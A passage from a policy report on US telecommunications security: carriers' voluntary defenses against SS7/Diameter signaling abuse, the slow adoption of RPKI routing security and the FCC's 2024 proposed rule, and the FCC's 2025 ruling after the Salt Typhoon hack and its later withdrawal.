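| Filter signaling messages from other networks | Carriers and the wholesale companies that connect them | AT&T, Sprint and T-Mobile reported filtering; Verizon reported a signaling firewall. |
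| Monitor traffic for suspicious messages | Carriers and the wholesale companies | AT&T, Sprint and T-Mobile reported monitoring. |
| Share information about threats | Carriers, industry bodies and government | AT&T, T-Mobile and Verizon reported sharing it. |
| Assess signaling security regularly | Carriers, using their own staff or outsiders | AT&T reported testing its network; Verizon reported tests in which specialists try to break in. |
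| Encourage customers to encrypt calls and messages | Carriers | T-Mobile and Verizon reported educating customers. |
| Install security gateways at the borders of Diameter networks | Carriers | Verizon reported following all of CSRIC's advice on Diameter. |
| Consider a North American "circle of trust" for joint protection | All operators in the region | The summary contains nothing on this. |

These replies are better evidence than the councils' old surveys because each company publicly described specific measures under its own name. But the companies were still describing their own work. They were also among the carriers best able to afford such measures, so their replies are little evidence about the hundreds of smaller carriers.

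In July 2020 the FCC announced "widespread adoption across the industry" of the Diameter measures, based on its staff's contacts with wireless companies. The FCC's *Chairman Pai Announces Industry Progress in Addressing Diameter Network Security Issue* (2020) described the work as "either completed or underway by most providers". It gave no numbers for either group, so the description would have been accurate even if only 10 of 100 providers had finished the work and another 45 had started it.

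### Evidence of continuing abuse

DHS had been warning about signaling for years. In its 2017 study of mobile security, it reported that many organizations seemed to be selling or sharing services "that could be used to spy on Americans", according to *Comment of Electronic Privacy Information Center* (Frascella, 2024). In 2018 DHS warned that "nefarious actors" might be exploiting SS7. These statements mostly described what attackers could do, with little detail about actual attacks.

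In February 2024 Wyden wrote to President Biden that foreign governments were using the weaknesses to track people, and asked for minimum security requirements for wireless carriers. A month later the FCC invited carriers and others to answer a much more detailed set of questions than before:

- Had anyone successfully used SS7 or Diameter to track customers since 2018, and how had carriers responded?
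- Which of CSRIC's recommendations had carriers followed, and what had prevented them from following the rest?
- Had smaller carriers protected location information, and if not, why not?
- Did carriers hire outside auditors, and should the FCC see the results?
- Did carriers lease their signaling addresses to other companies, including foreign ones?

The FCC also asked how it could gain "more confidence that those steps are effective". Four years after announcing widespread adoption of the measures, it evidently did not know how well they worked.

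In a public answer on April 29, 2024, Kevin Briggs, CISA's senior adviser for telecommunications, told the FCC about "numerous incidents" in which outsiders had obtained the locations of people using American networks. He also described apparently reliable information about eavesdropping on calls and texts, spyware delivered to phones, and foreign attempts to influence American voters by text message. Frascella wrote that some incidents were as recent as 2022.

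Briggs had seen nonpublic reports and served on the CSRIC group that wrote the SS7 advice, so the filing is much stronger evidence than a general warning. But Briggs ended the public comments by writing that much more could be said. Without the underlying reports, outsiders cannot tell how common the attacks were, or whether the attackers got past carriers' filters or found carriers that had none.

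The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group for which Frascella wrote, asked the FCC to require reports and audits where necessary. It argued that the FCC could already act, based on its power over unjust practices and on carriers' legal duty to protect customer data.

### The withheld report of 2022

In June 2022, outside experts completed a report on telecom security that CISA had commissioned. The report was unclassified, but CISA kept it from the public for more than four years. Wyden (2025), in *Nomination of Sean Plankey*, told the Senate that CISA had let his staff read the report at its office in 2023 but refused to give Congress a copy. The agency said the report was part of its internal deliberations. Wyden replied that it was a technical document full of facts the public had a right to know.

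EPIC requested the report in March 2024 and sued for it in 2025. In April 2025 Wyden objected to the Senate considering Plankey's nomination to lead CISA until the agency published the report. That July CISA said it intended to publish it, CyberScoop reported, and the Senate passed a bill by Wyden requiring the agency to do so. In November the bill was awaiting a House vote, according to MeriTalk, and CISA had still not released the report.

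CISA's spokeswoman said that month that the report was based on weaknesses dating back to the mid-1990s, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Dem lawmakers renew calls for release of delayed telecom security report* (2025). If CISA meant this as a reason to discount the report, it was a poor one, because carriers had had longer to fix old weaknesses than new ones.

On November 19, 2026, EPIC published a redacted copy of the report, obtained through its lawsuit. According to *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026), the report found "major structural vulnerabilities" and warned that attackers anywhere in the world could easily compromise American networks. This assessment came two years after the FCC announced industry-wide progress on Diameter.

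Wyden said that earlier publication would have given Congress time to require security standards that could have prevented the Salt Typhoon attack. Two former officials told Gallagher that the attackers did not use SS7 to get into American networks, although one said the group had used it for early reconnaissance. Signaling filters alone therefore probably would not have kept the attackers out. Broader standards might have helped if Congress had passed them and carriers had complied in time.

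The FCC's broader moves on carrier security in 2025 ended when it withdrew its ruling that November. None of the six tasks it gave CSRIC X in 2026 is specifically about signaling, though the groups on SIM farms and prolonged intrusions may address it. By September 2026, carriers had had voluntary advice on signaling for nine years. That month, Senators Mark Warner and Ted Cruz introduced a bill to create a group of government and industry experts that would write voluntary best practices for telecom security, according to *Bipartisan Senate leaders introduce bill to bolster telecom cybersecurity* (Starks, 2026).

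### Who pays and who is harmed

As with backup generators, the carrier pays for filters but much of the benefit goes to its customers. Customers notice an outage, however, and the victims of the German fraud could see that their money was gone, while people who are tracked may never find out.

Suppose filtering costs a carrier $5 million a year and prevents outsiders from tracking 1,000 subscribers, each of whom would have paid $10,000 to avoid it. The filters are worth $10 million to those subscribers, twice what they cost. But if only one victim in 100 would have found out and changed carriers, costing the company $2,000 in profit each time, the carrier saves $20,000 a year by installing them. The numbers are invented, but the gap between the benefit to subscribers and the benefit to the carrier would remain large under many other assumptions.

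Because the harm is hidden, security staff also have difficulty persuading their companies to spend money on protection. In its 2017 report, CSRIC wrote that without evidence of abuse, security staff find it "impossible" to justify the investment, and others regard the threat as "theoretical and academic". Much of that evidence comes from monitoring, which is part of what the staff want to fund, so a carrier that does not monitor will find few attacks and may reasonably conclude that it has no problem.

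CSRIC proposed that carriers share reports of attacks, perhaps through a third party that would protect them from punishment. This could help staff at a careful carrier persuade managers to spend more on security, but it would do less about a carrier that never looks for attacks, since it would have none to report.

Leasing access to the signaling network creates another conflict of interest, because the carrier earns the fee while other carriers' customers may be harmed if the lessee misuses the access. CSRIC recommended contracts that forbid partners from exploiting their connections, but these contracts protect customers only if carriers check what their partners do.

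Carriers have some reasons of their own to act. Attackers also use signaling to get service without paying, which costs carriers money, and some of the same filters stop both this fraud and spying. A public scandal could be expensive too. These reasons may explain why the largest carriers installed filters without a rule requiring them, but they are weaker for a small carrier with few likely targets among its customers and no signaling specialist on staff.

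### How much did carriers do?

The evidence suggests that the large carriers partly acted on the warnings, though their defenses remain unverified. Within about a year of CSRIC's first report, they had described specific defenses to the FCC, and CSRIC found in 2018 that many American networks had taken significant steps while many foreign ones had not. The continuing incidents could reflect weak filters, good filters at some carriers and none at others, or attacks on Americans through networks abroad.

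Carriers are right that encrypting signaling messages along their whole route would require cooperation from companies in many countries, most of them outside the FCC's jurisdiction. An American carrier also has limited control over what happens on the foreign networks its customers use while traveling. But it can inspect messages entering its own network, which is why CSRIC gave priority to filtering.

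The industry also wants to replace old equipment. In December 2025, Robert Mayer of USTelecom asked Congress to help smaller companies pay for this, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Signal Under Siege* (2026). Replacement will remove some weaknesses, but it is a slow way to stop current attacks. In 2024 the FCC still described SS7 and Diameter as the foundation of mobile networks, especially for roaming. The prospect of replacement can even delay protection, as Simpson warned in 2016.

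The word "unheeded" fits the federal government better. DHS studied the weaknesses, CISA commissioned a report and then withheld it, and the FCC repeatedly asked carriers about their progress. Yet Wyden told the Senate in April 2025 that there was still no federal rule requiring telephone companies to meet minimum cybersecurity standards.

Mayer repeated the industry's usual objection to checklists at the same hearing, and CSRIC did expect attackers to look for other routes once carriers blocked the familiar ones. That is a good argument against writing a permanent list of forbidden messages into law, but a weaker one against requiring carriers to have their defenses tested every year by independent specialists, fix any weaknesses found and report the results confidentially to the FCC. The testers could update their methods as attackers did, and the FCC would learn whether the filters worked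 at small carriers as well as large ones.

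## Internet routing security, from advice to a proposed rule

Internet routing has the same basic weakness as the signaling network. Engineers designed it for a small group of networks that trusted one another, and it now connects tens of thousands. The FCC and its councils have encouraged providers to protect it since at least 2012, and in June 2024 the FCC proposed requiring broadband providers to report their progress. Part of the recommended protection is visible to anyone on the internet, so outsiders can, unusually, measure its adoption without asking the companies.

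### How a false route spreads

The internet had more than 82,900 separately run networks in January 2025, according to the Communications Sector Coordinating Council's industry guide *Deploying Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI)* (2025). They belong to internet providers, cloud companies, schools, banks and others. The networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce to their neighbors which blocks of internet addresses they can reach. BGP came into use in the early 1990s, when there were fewer than 2,000 networks, and it has no built-in way to check whether an announcement is true.

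Suppose that a broadband provider connects directly to a bank and to a web-hosting company, each with its own network. A false announcement could work like this:

1. The bank holds a block of 256 addresses and announces it to the provider.
2. The provider's routers, the machines that direct traffic, record the route. They then announce to the hosting company that traffic for the bank can go through the provider.
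3. Someone at the hosting company makes its router announce that 128 of the bank's addresses are in the hosting company's network.
4. The provider's routers now have two routes for those 128 addresses. Routers prefer the route for the smaller, more specific block, so they send the bank's traffic to the hosting company.

The hosting company can discard the traffic, which cuts off the bank's customers. If it has another connection to the bank, it can also copy the traffic and pass it on without anyone noticing. A mistyped setting can divert traffic in the same way as an attack. If the provider repeats the false announcement to its other neighbors, the problem spreads.

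CSRIC's *Secure BGP Deployment* (2013) reported that large diversions, involving the addresses of many networks at once, happened once or twice a month and lasted from a few minutes to a few hours. It also cited research that found 4,000 possible diversions in 2009, many of which may have been legitimate changes. The 2025 guide reports nearly seven routing incidents a day. These counts use different definitions, so they don't show whether the problem has grown.

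Motives are even harder to establish. The guide attributes a 2010 diversion of traffic through China to state-sponsored hackers, but CSRIC warned that outsiders generally cannot tell an attack from a mistake without more information.

### Publishing records and rejecting routes

The main defense is the Resource Public Key Infrastructure, or RPKI. It builds on the existing system for assigning internet addresses, which the American Registry for Internet Numbers (ARIN) runs in North America. A company that holds a block of addresses can publish a digitally signed record of which network may announce them. Other networks can check the announcements they receive against these records and reject any that conflict.

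A company can publish records without rejecting routes, and vice versa. In the example, the bank would publish the record and the provider would do the checking.

| Has the bank published a record? | Does the provider check announcements? | What happens to the false route |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The provider rejects it. |
| Yes | No | The provider accepts it. |
| No | Yes | The provider has nothing to compare it with and would normally accept it. |
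| No | No | The provider accepts it. |

A faulty record can interrupt service. Suppose the bank buys connections from two providers that both announce its addresses, but its record lists only one of them. Networks that check the record will reject the genuine route through the other provider. Such mistakes do little harm while few networks check records, but the harm grows as more networks do.

RPKI also leaves a large gap because the check covers only the network where a route ends. The hosting company could falsely announce a direct link to the bank, and the announcement would match the bank's record because it names the bank's network as the endpoint. The provider would probably still prefer its own direct link, but a more distant network might choose the false route.

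Traffic can also take the wrong path by accident. CSRIC cited a study that had recorded 9.6 million route announcements since January 2008 in which one very large network appeared to carry traffic between two others for free, probably by mistake. Nobody had measured how much harm these did. Engineers have designed ways to check the whole path, but in its proposed rule, *Reporting on Border Gateway Protocol Risk Mitigation Progress; Secure Internet Routing* (2024), the FCC considered none of them ready for use.

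### Why each network may wait for the rest

The bank's record protects it only when traffic comes from networks that check such records, and checking helps only for destinations that have published them. Each company can therefore reasonably wait for others to act.

Suppose 100 networks of equal size all exchange the same amount of traffic, and 40 publish records and 30 check them. Then only about 12 percent of the traffic (30 percent of 40 percent) is protected. A network that starts to publish protects about 30 percent of the traffic it receives, and one that starts to check protects about 40 percent of the traffic it sends. If every company thinks the work is worthwhile only when it protects more than 50 percent of that traffic, nobody else will start, even though all would be better off if everyone did both.

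Real networks differ greatly in size, which makes the problem easier to solve. Small providers usually reach the rest of the internet through larger ones, so a large provider that rejects false routes also protects the small providers behind it. If a few of the largest companies began checking routes together, publishing routing records would become worthwhile for many others.

Gill, Schapira and Goldberg (2013) described a more severe version of the problem in *Let the Market Drive Deployment*. They thought that concern about security alone was unlikely to start the adoption of methods for checking whole paths, because these methods improve security only after many networks have adopted them.

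Competition can make the delay worse. Providers told the FCC that they could not require business customers to publish records for their own addresses, because those customers could switch to a provider without that requirement. By this account, a careful provider could lose business, although carriers often argue that competition punishes unreliable companies.

### The pledge of 2012

Early in 2012, the FCC (2012) reported that it had asked CSRIC III for voluntary practices to speed up the use of secure routing, and for ways to measure how well they worked. On March 22 the council adopted recommendations on route hijacking, domain-name fraud and botnets (networks of infected computers). AT&T, CenturyLink, Comcast, Cox, Sprint, Time Warner Cable and Verizon agreed to carry them out, according to Next TV's *ISPs Agree to Voluntary Cybersecurity Regime*.

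Companies like these could have ended the waiting by acting together. But when the council gave detailed advice on RPKI a year later, it asked for little that anyone could verify. It told networks to begin publishing records but to adopt the checks cautiously and in stages. At first they should treat a conflict with a record as one sign among several that a route was suspicious. They should reject routes automatically only once they were highly confident in the data. The council deliberately set no dates and left each network free to decide whether and how to use the records.

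Level 3, a large network operator in the working group, disagreed with the balance of the recommendations. The group's makeup probably doesn't explain the mild wording, because unlike CSRIC's later group on SS7 signaling, it included academics, and Jennifer Rexford of Princeton University was a co-chair.

There were good technical reasons for caution in 2013. Few companies had experience with RPKI, and the group worried about both mistakes and deliberate manipulation. If networks around the world automatically follow the records, anyone who can alter a record can cut a network off from much of the internet. But without deadlines, nobody could show that a company had broken its promise on routing.

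In July 2014 the FCC (2014) said that companies had not given it enough information for "a meaningful understanding" of how effective the 2012 recommendations were or what companies had learned from using them. It asked what progress they had made, what had hindered them and whether they had found better alternatives. It also cited a security firm's investigation of recent route hijacking, whose victims included financial institutions and governments in the United States, South Korea, Germany and elsewhere. CSRIC IV addressed routing again in a later report that cited its predecessor's work.

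The industry also had its own program, Mutually Agreed Norms for Routing Security (MANRS). The Internet Society, a nonprofit that promotes an open and secure internet, developed MANRS and still supports it. Joining is voluntary, but MANRS publishes data on whether its members' networks maintain their records, so their compliance is easier to check than compliance with the 2012 pledge.

### From an inquiry to a proposed rule

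The FCC opened a formal inquiry, *Secure Internet Routing* (2022), on February 28, 2022, four days after Russia invaded Ukraine. The Department of Homeland Security had warned American organizations about cyberattacks linked to the conflict, according to the Benton Institute's *FCC Launches Inquiry into Internet Routing Vulnerabilities*. Fierce Network reported that the FCC feared the Russian government might exploit weaknesses in BGP.

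About 40 organizations submitted comments. A law firm's review, *Tech Stakeholders Help FCC Consider Internet Security*, concluded that the comments favored going slowly and letting promising work continue. Hall, Kolkman and colleagues (2022), in *Comments of Internet Society*, stressed the technical community's own efforts.

On June 6, 2024, the FCC voted unanimously to propose a rule, as the Internet Society's *FCC Moves Ahead on Internet Routing Security Rules* (2024) noted. The proposal had three main parts:

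- **Plans.** Every broadband provider would write a plan describing how it publishes records and checks routes, and update it each year. A general statement that the provider followed a "risk-based approach" would not be enough.
- **Filing.** AT&T, Altice, Charter, Comcast, Cox, Lumen, T-Mobile, TDS and Verizon would file their first plans confidentially, with a corporate officer vouching for them. Other providers would show theirs to FCC staff on request. One of the nine could stop filing once records covered at least 90 percent of the routes it announced for addresses it controlled.
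- **Quarterly data.** The largest providers would report which of their address blocks had records and which did not. The FCC would publish the answers for each company.

This would have required providers to report, but not to reach any particular level of security. A provider could file an honest plan showing slow progress without breaking the rule, though the FCC expected that it might set goals and deadlines if progress was too slow. The FCC also asked for comment on stronger measures, including giving the largest networks one year to check routes, forbidding providers from signing new contracts with business customers that had no plan to publish records, and making providers take back addresses they had leased to customers who refused to publish.

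The contract terms would have dealt most directly with the waiting problem. If every provider had to insist on records, a customer could not avoid the work by switching providers. The terms would also have intruded the most on private business, and the FCC recognized that they could disrupt some customers' service.

The White House took a less forceful approach that September. *Roadmap to Enhancing Internet Routing Security* (2024), from its Office of the National Cyber Director, made more than a dozen recommendations to network operators and the government, MeriTalk reported. The office also set up a working group with CISA to develop guidance. Harry Coker, who led the office, said the government was "leading by example", according to GovCIO Media's *New White House Roadmap Looks to Secure Internet Routing*. The administration expected service agreements with the address registry to cover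 more than 60 percent of the government's announced addresses by the end of the year, a step toward agencies publishing records.

### What the adoption figures show

The figures below count only published records. The US figures come from the FCC's proposal, the worldwide figure from the 2025 industry guide, and the European figure from TechSpot's report on the White House roadmap. TechSpot's wording does not distinguish publishing records from rejecting invalid routes, but its figure probably counts only records.

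| Date | Measure | Share with published records |
|---|---|---|
| Probably December 2023 | Traffic from federal government networks | Less than 1% |
| Probably December 2023 | Traffic from other US networks | 36% |
| May 2024 | US networks | 38% |
| 2024 | Routes worldwide | Just over 50% |
| 2024 | Routes in Europe | About 70% |

The FCC dated the two lowest figures to December 2024, six months after it published them, so it probably meant 2023. The figures also count different things. For example, a small college and AT&T each count as one network, although AT&T handles far more traffic.

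Rejecting false routes is the step that depends most on large providers, but much less information is available about it. Records are public, while providers discard false routes inside their own equipment, where outsiders can't directly observe it. Researchers estimate how common checking is by testing samples of routes, and the FCC found in 2024 that no public source measured it comprehensively. The agency described support for checking as "limited or incomplete".

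Supporters of voluntary adoption can point to the growth of RPKI, which was in its early stages in 2013. By 2024, more than half the world's routes had RPKI records, so some networks clearly did not wait for others to adopt it first. The United States had no general rule requiring providers to publish these records, and the FCC acknowledged that use had increased over several years.

Twelve years after the pledge, only 38 percent of US networks published records. Polk (2024), in *US Government Networks Get a Security Boost*, wrote for the Internet Society that the country had long lagged behind the rest of the world. Europe's higher share suggests that the United States could have moved faster, but it doesn't show that a rule was necessary, since European networks may also have acted voluntarily.

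Low adoption by federal agencies weakens the argument that private incentives were the main obstacle. The agencies do not compete for customers, yet records covered less than 1 percent of their traffic. Paperwork probably contributed, because the White House plan called for agencies to sign service agreements with the registry as well as publish records.

None of these figures shows whether the seven companies kept their 2012 pledge. The 2025 guide says that RPKI is a high priority for most major network providers but a lower one for other organizations, which worry more about threats such as ransomware and fraud. If that is right, the large providers could have published nearly all their own records while the national figure stayed low. The FCC's quarterly reports would have shown whether each company had kept the part of the pledge about publishing records.

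### The arguments over the proposal

The 2025 guide attributes slow adoption partly to complexity, the need for testing and, in some cases, the cost of new equipment and software. It calls on companies and government agencies to speed up adoption. Its contributors, who included AT&T, Comcast, Verizon, the Internet Society and several trade associations, did not dispute that networks should do more, but there was still disagreement over how far the FCC should compel adoption.

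Providers' most convincing objection is that they do not control many of the addresses they carry. Some customers obtain addresses directly from the registry, and others hold addresses a provider has reassigned to them. Only the customer can publish the record for these addresses. The FCC agreed that providers do not control a substantial portion of American addresses, so a rule that covered only providers' own addresses would miss them. The 90 percent threshold therefore excluded addresses the provider did not control.

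The objection does not apply to checking, because each provider decides for itself whether to check. It is also weak against reporting, since the proposal let a provider explain which records it could not publish and why.

Engineers' broader concern was that operators should keep control of how their networks choose routes. CSRIC put great weight on this in 2013, partly because a faulty change to BGP can spread so far. This concern is a good reason to avoid a rule that prescribes the details of filtering. The FCC's main proposal did not prescribe them, though a one-year deadline for checking would have left operators less free to decide when they were ready.

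Security agencies were more favorable to FCC action. The FCC said its reporting plan was consistent with comments that the Defense Department, the Justice Department and CISA filed on the 2022 inquiry. These agencies had national security reasons to want faster progress and would not have had to pay the providers' costs.

### Where the proposal stands

The FCC based its authority mainly on its recent decision to treat broadband as a telecommunications service, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Proposes Secure Routing Plans for Providers* (2024). The Sixth Circuit removed that basis in January 2025, before the agency had adopted a rule.

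The proceeding remained open in August 2026, when the FCC's *Unified Agenda of Federal Regulatory and Deregulatory Actions* (2026) listed it under "Long-Term Actions". The label means little by itself, because all twelve of the public safety bureau's entries carried it. The loss of the main legal basis is a better reason to expect no rule soon. As of December 2026, the FCC had apparently neither adopted nor withdrawn the proposal, and providers had no duty under it to write plans or report data.

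The FCC has meanwhile continued to favor advice on related subjects. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Issues Cybersecurity Best Practices for Defending Against Ransomware Attacks* (2026) described a notice on ransomware as a sign of the agency's "continued emphasis on voluntary guidance".

The nine companies could supply much of the missing information without a rule. Outsiders have trouble calculating each company's share of published records, mainly because large providers hold addresses under many registry names, which can change at any time. If each company published a current list of those names, researchers could work out most of the rest from public data. They would still need the companies' help to learn which false routes each one rejects.

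## Salt Typhoon and the withdrawn cybersecurity ruling, 2024 to 2026

Outsiders can look up a carrier's routing records, but they usually cannot see whether it has updated its equipment or protected its administrators' accounts. In September 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that hackers linked to China had broken into American communications companies, and it became clear that some had neglected such basic precautions. The FCC responded in January 2025 by declaring that the law already required carriers to take these precautions. Ten months later, under new leadership, it withdrew the ruling and went back to relying mainly on voluntary efforts.

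### What the hackers did

The hacking group Salt Typhoon broke into at least eight US communications companies, by the FCC's count, in a campaign that affected dozens of countries. The Record's *Lawmakers introduce bill for voluntary telecom cyber rules after Salt Typhoon hacks* reports that the group breached at least nine, including Verizon, AT&T and Lumen, and had access for years.

The Salt Typhoon hackers obtained records of whom people called, when, for how long and from where, and in some cases intercepted calls and texts. They reportedly focused on about 150 prominent targets, including Donald Trump, JD Vance, Senator Chuck Schumer and members of Kamala Harris's staff. Outage reports would probably not have revealed any of this. According to Starks, federal officials were still warning about the group in 2026.

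The hackers used publicly known vulnerabilities and other avoidable weaknesses, the FCC wrote, citing an advisory from the National Security Agency and other agencies. They did not rely on "zero-day" vulnerabilities, which are flaws that nobody has yet disclosed. In *Warner Responds to FCC Rollback of Salt Typhoon Cybersecurity Rules* (2025), Senator Mark Warner listed basic failures such as staff reusing passwords and some accounts with extensive powers lacking multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity.

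This finding matters for judging voluntary practices because the advice existed and carriers had not fully carried it out. An attack that nobody knew was possible could have succeeded even against a carrier that followed all the published advice. AT&T and Verizon were among the victims, although in 2022 CTIA, the wireless association, had described them and T-Mobile as following practices in line with the NIST cybersecurity framework. That description may have been true, since the framework sets no minimum level of security.

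Even a high rate of adoption can leave a network vulnerable. If a carrier with 10,000 routers installs a security update on 99 percent of them, it could truthfully report that the work is almost finished. An attacker would still have 100 vulnerable routers to choose from and might need only one.

The carriers' trade associations replied that private companies alone cannot defend themselves against a state with unlimited resources. That is a fair point, because attackers who find one route closed will look for another and may have undisclosed vulnerabilities in reserve. But Biden administration officials said that basic precautions would have made the campaign much riskier, harder and more expensive for China, not that they would have made the networks impenetrable.

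### The January 2025 ruling

On January 15, 2025, five days before the change of administration, the FCC adopted a declaratory ruling based on the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA). Congress passed CALEA in 1994 so that investigators with legal authority could still conduct wiretaps as telephone technology changed. Section 105 of the Act is meant to keep anyone else from using carriers' equipment to listen in. The FCC's argument went as follows:

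1. Under section 105, a carrier "shall ensure" that interception of communications within its switching premises can happen only with lawful authorization and the active involvement of one of its employees. The same applies to access to call-identifying information, such as the numbers at each end of a call.
2. If only authorized interception may take place, the carrier has to prevent all other interception. It makes no difference whether the intruder is a police officer without a warrant or a foreign spy.
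3. Intruders can reach switches through office computers, customer websites or suppliers' systems, so protecting the switches alone is not enough.
4. A carrier is therefore unlikely to meet its duty without basic security across the whole company. This includes limiting access according to employees' roles, changing default passwords, requiring strong ones and using multifactor authentication.

The FCC had already found in 2019 that section 105 required carriers to avoid suppliers whose equipment might allow illegal surveillance. The new ruling extended that duty to how carriers ran their networks.

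The FCC added that a carrier would appear to fall short if it left known vulnerabilities unpatched or ignored best practices "known to be necessary in response to identified exploits". On this reading, a voluntary practice could become part of a legal duty once attackers began to exploit the weakness it addressed. The FCC would not have needed to write a rule for each practice, but carriers would have had to judge for themselves when a practice had become compulsory.

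The ruling took effect immediately. A separate proposal would have taken effect only if the FCC adopted it. It would have required a much wider group of communications companies to write, update and carry out security plans covering both cyberattacks and risks from suppliers. Companies would also have had to take reasonable measures to keep their systems working and their data confidential and accurate, and to certify each year that they had a plan.

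### The case for withdrawing it

In February 2025 the trade associations CTIA, NCTA and USTelecom asked the FCC to reverse the ruling. The privacy group EPIC opposed them. On November 20 the FCC voted two to one to withdraw both the ruling and the proposal. Chairman Brendan Carr and Commissioner Olivia Trusty voted in favor, and Commissioner Anna Gomez dissented.

The majority's best legal argument was about enforcement. CALEA lets the FCC write and enforce rules, but appears to leave direct enforcement of the statute to the courts. The FCC had accepted this distinction in 2006, when it wrote the requirements of another section of CALEA into rules so that it could enforce them. EPIC pointed to the FCC's power to make rules under CALEA and to several sections of the Communications Act that might cover security. The majority answered that the power to make rules did not let the FCC skip rulemaking,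 and that other statutes could not justify a ruling about what CALEA means.

EPIC and Gomez have more support on the underlying duty. GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act to Order on Reconsideration* (2026) explains that Congress told the FCC to write rules requiring carriers to prevent any unauthorized interception. This suggests that Congress expected carriers to prevent intrusions, though most of the rules it described concern how carriers supervise their own staff. The instruction also supports the majority's view that the duty should come through rules. But that was a reason to continue the rulemaking that had just begun, and the majority ended it.

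The commissioners also disagreed over the words "switching premises." The majority said the January ruling had stretched a duty covering activity inside those premises to carriers' entire networks. Gomez quoted the section and concluded that it imposes an affirmative duty to provide cybersecurity, but did not explain how far beyond the switches the duty extends. The earlier FCC had reasoned that even a well-protected switch is vulnerable if an intruder can reach it from an unprotected system.

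That reasoning justifies precautions elsewhere in a company when they protect the switches. It is a weaker basis for a duty to secure every system the company owns, including those with no connection to the switches.

The majority also relied on the meaning of "interception". CALEA borrows its definition from federal wiretap law, which courts have generally limited to capturing a communication in transit, while copying stored messages is a different offense. The majority argued that requiring passwords and access controls went beyond section 105 because they protect stored data as well as live calls.

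This is less convincing, because a precaution can be necessary to protect live calls even if it also protects other things. The distinction does matter for what Salt Typhoon took. It could exclude much of the theft of stored information, but it would not exclude the calls that the hackers intercepted live. The stolen call records are a harder case, because they contain much the same details as call-identifying information, but the majority read that term narrowly too.

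### Did collaboration work better?

The majority also objected on policy grounds, arguing that the ruling would not improve security. It considered the ruling too vague, because carriers had to prevent all unauthorized interception without guidance on which weaknesses to fix first. The majority also considered the ruling too rigid, because the same duty applied to every carrier regardless of size or risk. Carr said that no intelligence official had encouraged him to vote for the ruling in January, and that he had been told it would discourage cooperation.

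A security requirement could plausibly discourage candor, but the FCC's unadopted plan to shield confidential security meetings from enforcement had addressed that risk. The FCC could have combined such a shield with a requirement, so the risk was not necessarily a reason to have no requirement.

Gomez argued that the FCC should address vagueness by writing a clearer rule. She had proposed a bipartisan rulemaking to refine the requirements, but the majority declined. She noted that the majority's order listed carriers' existing security duties under securities law, state law and other FCC rules. In her view, the list showed that the FCC accepted the need for some requirements and that the existing ones had not dealt with the weaknesses Salt Typhoon exploited.

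The majority said collaboration had "demonstrable benefits". Its main evidence was an October 2025 letter from the same three associations that had asked it to withdraw the ruling. According to the letter, some carriers quickly gave federal agencies technical signs of the attack, and the agencies used these to help other carriers find and remove the hackers. A rule might not have produced this benefit as quickly.

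But it came after the hackers had broken in. Carriers had been working with the government for years through the councils and other bodies, and some had still not fixed known weaknesses. Gomez wrote that if voluntary cooperation had been enough, the FCC would not have been dealing with Salt Typhoon. This slightly overstates the case, since mandatory precautions can fail too. Her more practical complaint was that the FCC had set no objectives or milestones by which the public could judge the new approach.

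Trusty replied that the FCC would hold carriers accountable through monitoring, enforcement and future rules where appropriate. Monitoring would need facts about each carrier, but the order did not require carriers to provide them.

### What the carriers said they had done

The associations' letter, dated October 16, 2025, described steps that carriers had taken after Salt Typhoon. The table lists each step, as the FCC summarized it, and what it would take to check it.

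| Step | Could an outsider check it? |
|---|---|
| Installing security updates faster | Yes, by comparing the date of each update with the date the carrier installed it. |
| Updating controls on who can use which systems, and reviewing remote access | In part. A tester could try the controls, but a review may change nothing. |
| Turning off unnecessary outbound connections, so that intruders cannot move around easily | Yes, from equipment settings, once someone decides which connections are necessary. |
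| Setting up ways to review logs of network activity | Yes, though a record of a review does not show how careful it was. |
| Searching for hidden intruders and studying signs of known attacks | With difficulty. Finding nothing could mean a clean network or a poor search. |
| Strengthening security terms in suppliers' contracts | Yes, by reading the contracts. |
| Investing in "zero trust", an approach that does not assume users or devices inside a network are safe | The spending is easy to count, but the added security is not. |
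| Preparing for evolving threats | No. The description is too general. |

Several of these steps would be easy to measure if carriers opened their records, but the summary gives no figures for any of them. A carrier that cut its average time to install updates from 180 days to 170 could say it was installing them faster. The summary also does not mention multifactor authentication, although Warner had named the lack of it as one of the basic failures. Carriers may have included it in their updated access controls.

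According to the letter, leading carriers had also set up a new center for sharing information about threats as they happened, and security chiefs from American and Canadian carriers had started a forum. They promised to extend the forum to "like-minded countries" that autumn, the only commitment in the FCC's summary with a date.

According to the FCC, carriers had taken the security steps "where practical and commensurate with the risk". There are good reasons for such a qualifier. Updating old equipment, for example, can interrupt service. But each carrier decides what is practical and, unlike under the 2013 rule on 911 service, does not have to tell anyone what it left out.

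It is also unclear how many carriers took these steps. At the start of its order, the FCC wrote that "providers" had agreed to strengthen their networks, and called this a significant change since January. It later credited "some carriers" with additional measures, but did not say which carriers had done what. In contrast, the carriers had given their earlier replies on signaling security under their own names.

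The FCC could have made the letter much more informative by following up with each large carrier to ask what share of its administrator accounts used multifactor authentication and how many of its devices still had the vulnerabilities that Salt Typhoon exploited.

### GAO's decision on the withdrawal

In January 2026 Senator Maria Cantwell asked GAO whether the FCC should have sent the withdrawal order to Congress. The Congressional Review Act of 1996 requires agencies to submit each new rule to both houses and to the head of GAO before it takes effect. Congress then has 60 days to use special procedures to reject the rule.

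The FCC had not submitted the order. The agency told GAO that the order resulted from an adjudication, a decision about how existing law applies to particular facts. It said that it had not adopted or repealed any rule and had only restored the previous situation. The Federal Register (2025) had printed the order among its notices in December 2025.

On July 29, 2026, GAO concluded that the order was a rule rather than an adjudication. An adjudication normally decides a matter for particular parties, such as a company seeking a license, but this order applied to every carrier under CALEA. It also removed duties that the January ruling had imposed on carriers and set out how the FCC would interpret the law in future. GAO relied on a 2012 appeals court decision, which found that another FCC declaratory ruling had "all the hallmarks" of rulemaking because it set deadlines for state and local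 governments across the country.

The FCC had partly supported GAO's position by criticizing the previous majority for issuing the January ruling without a rulemaking. If announcing a general duty for all carriers calls for a rulemaking, canceling that duty seems to call for one too. The same reasoning could count against the January ruling, but nobody had asked GAO about that ruling, and GAO did not decide the question.

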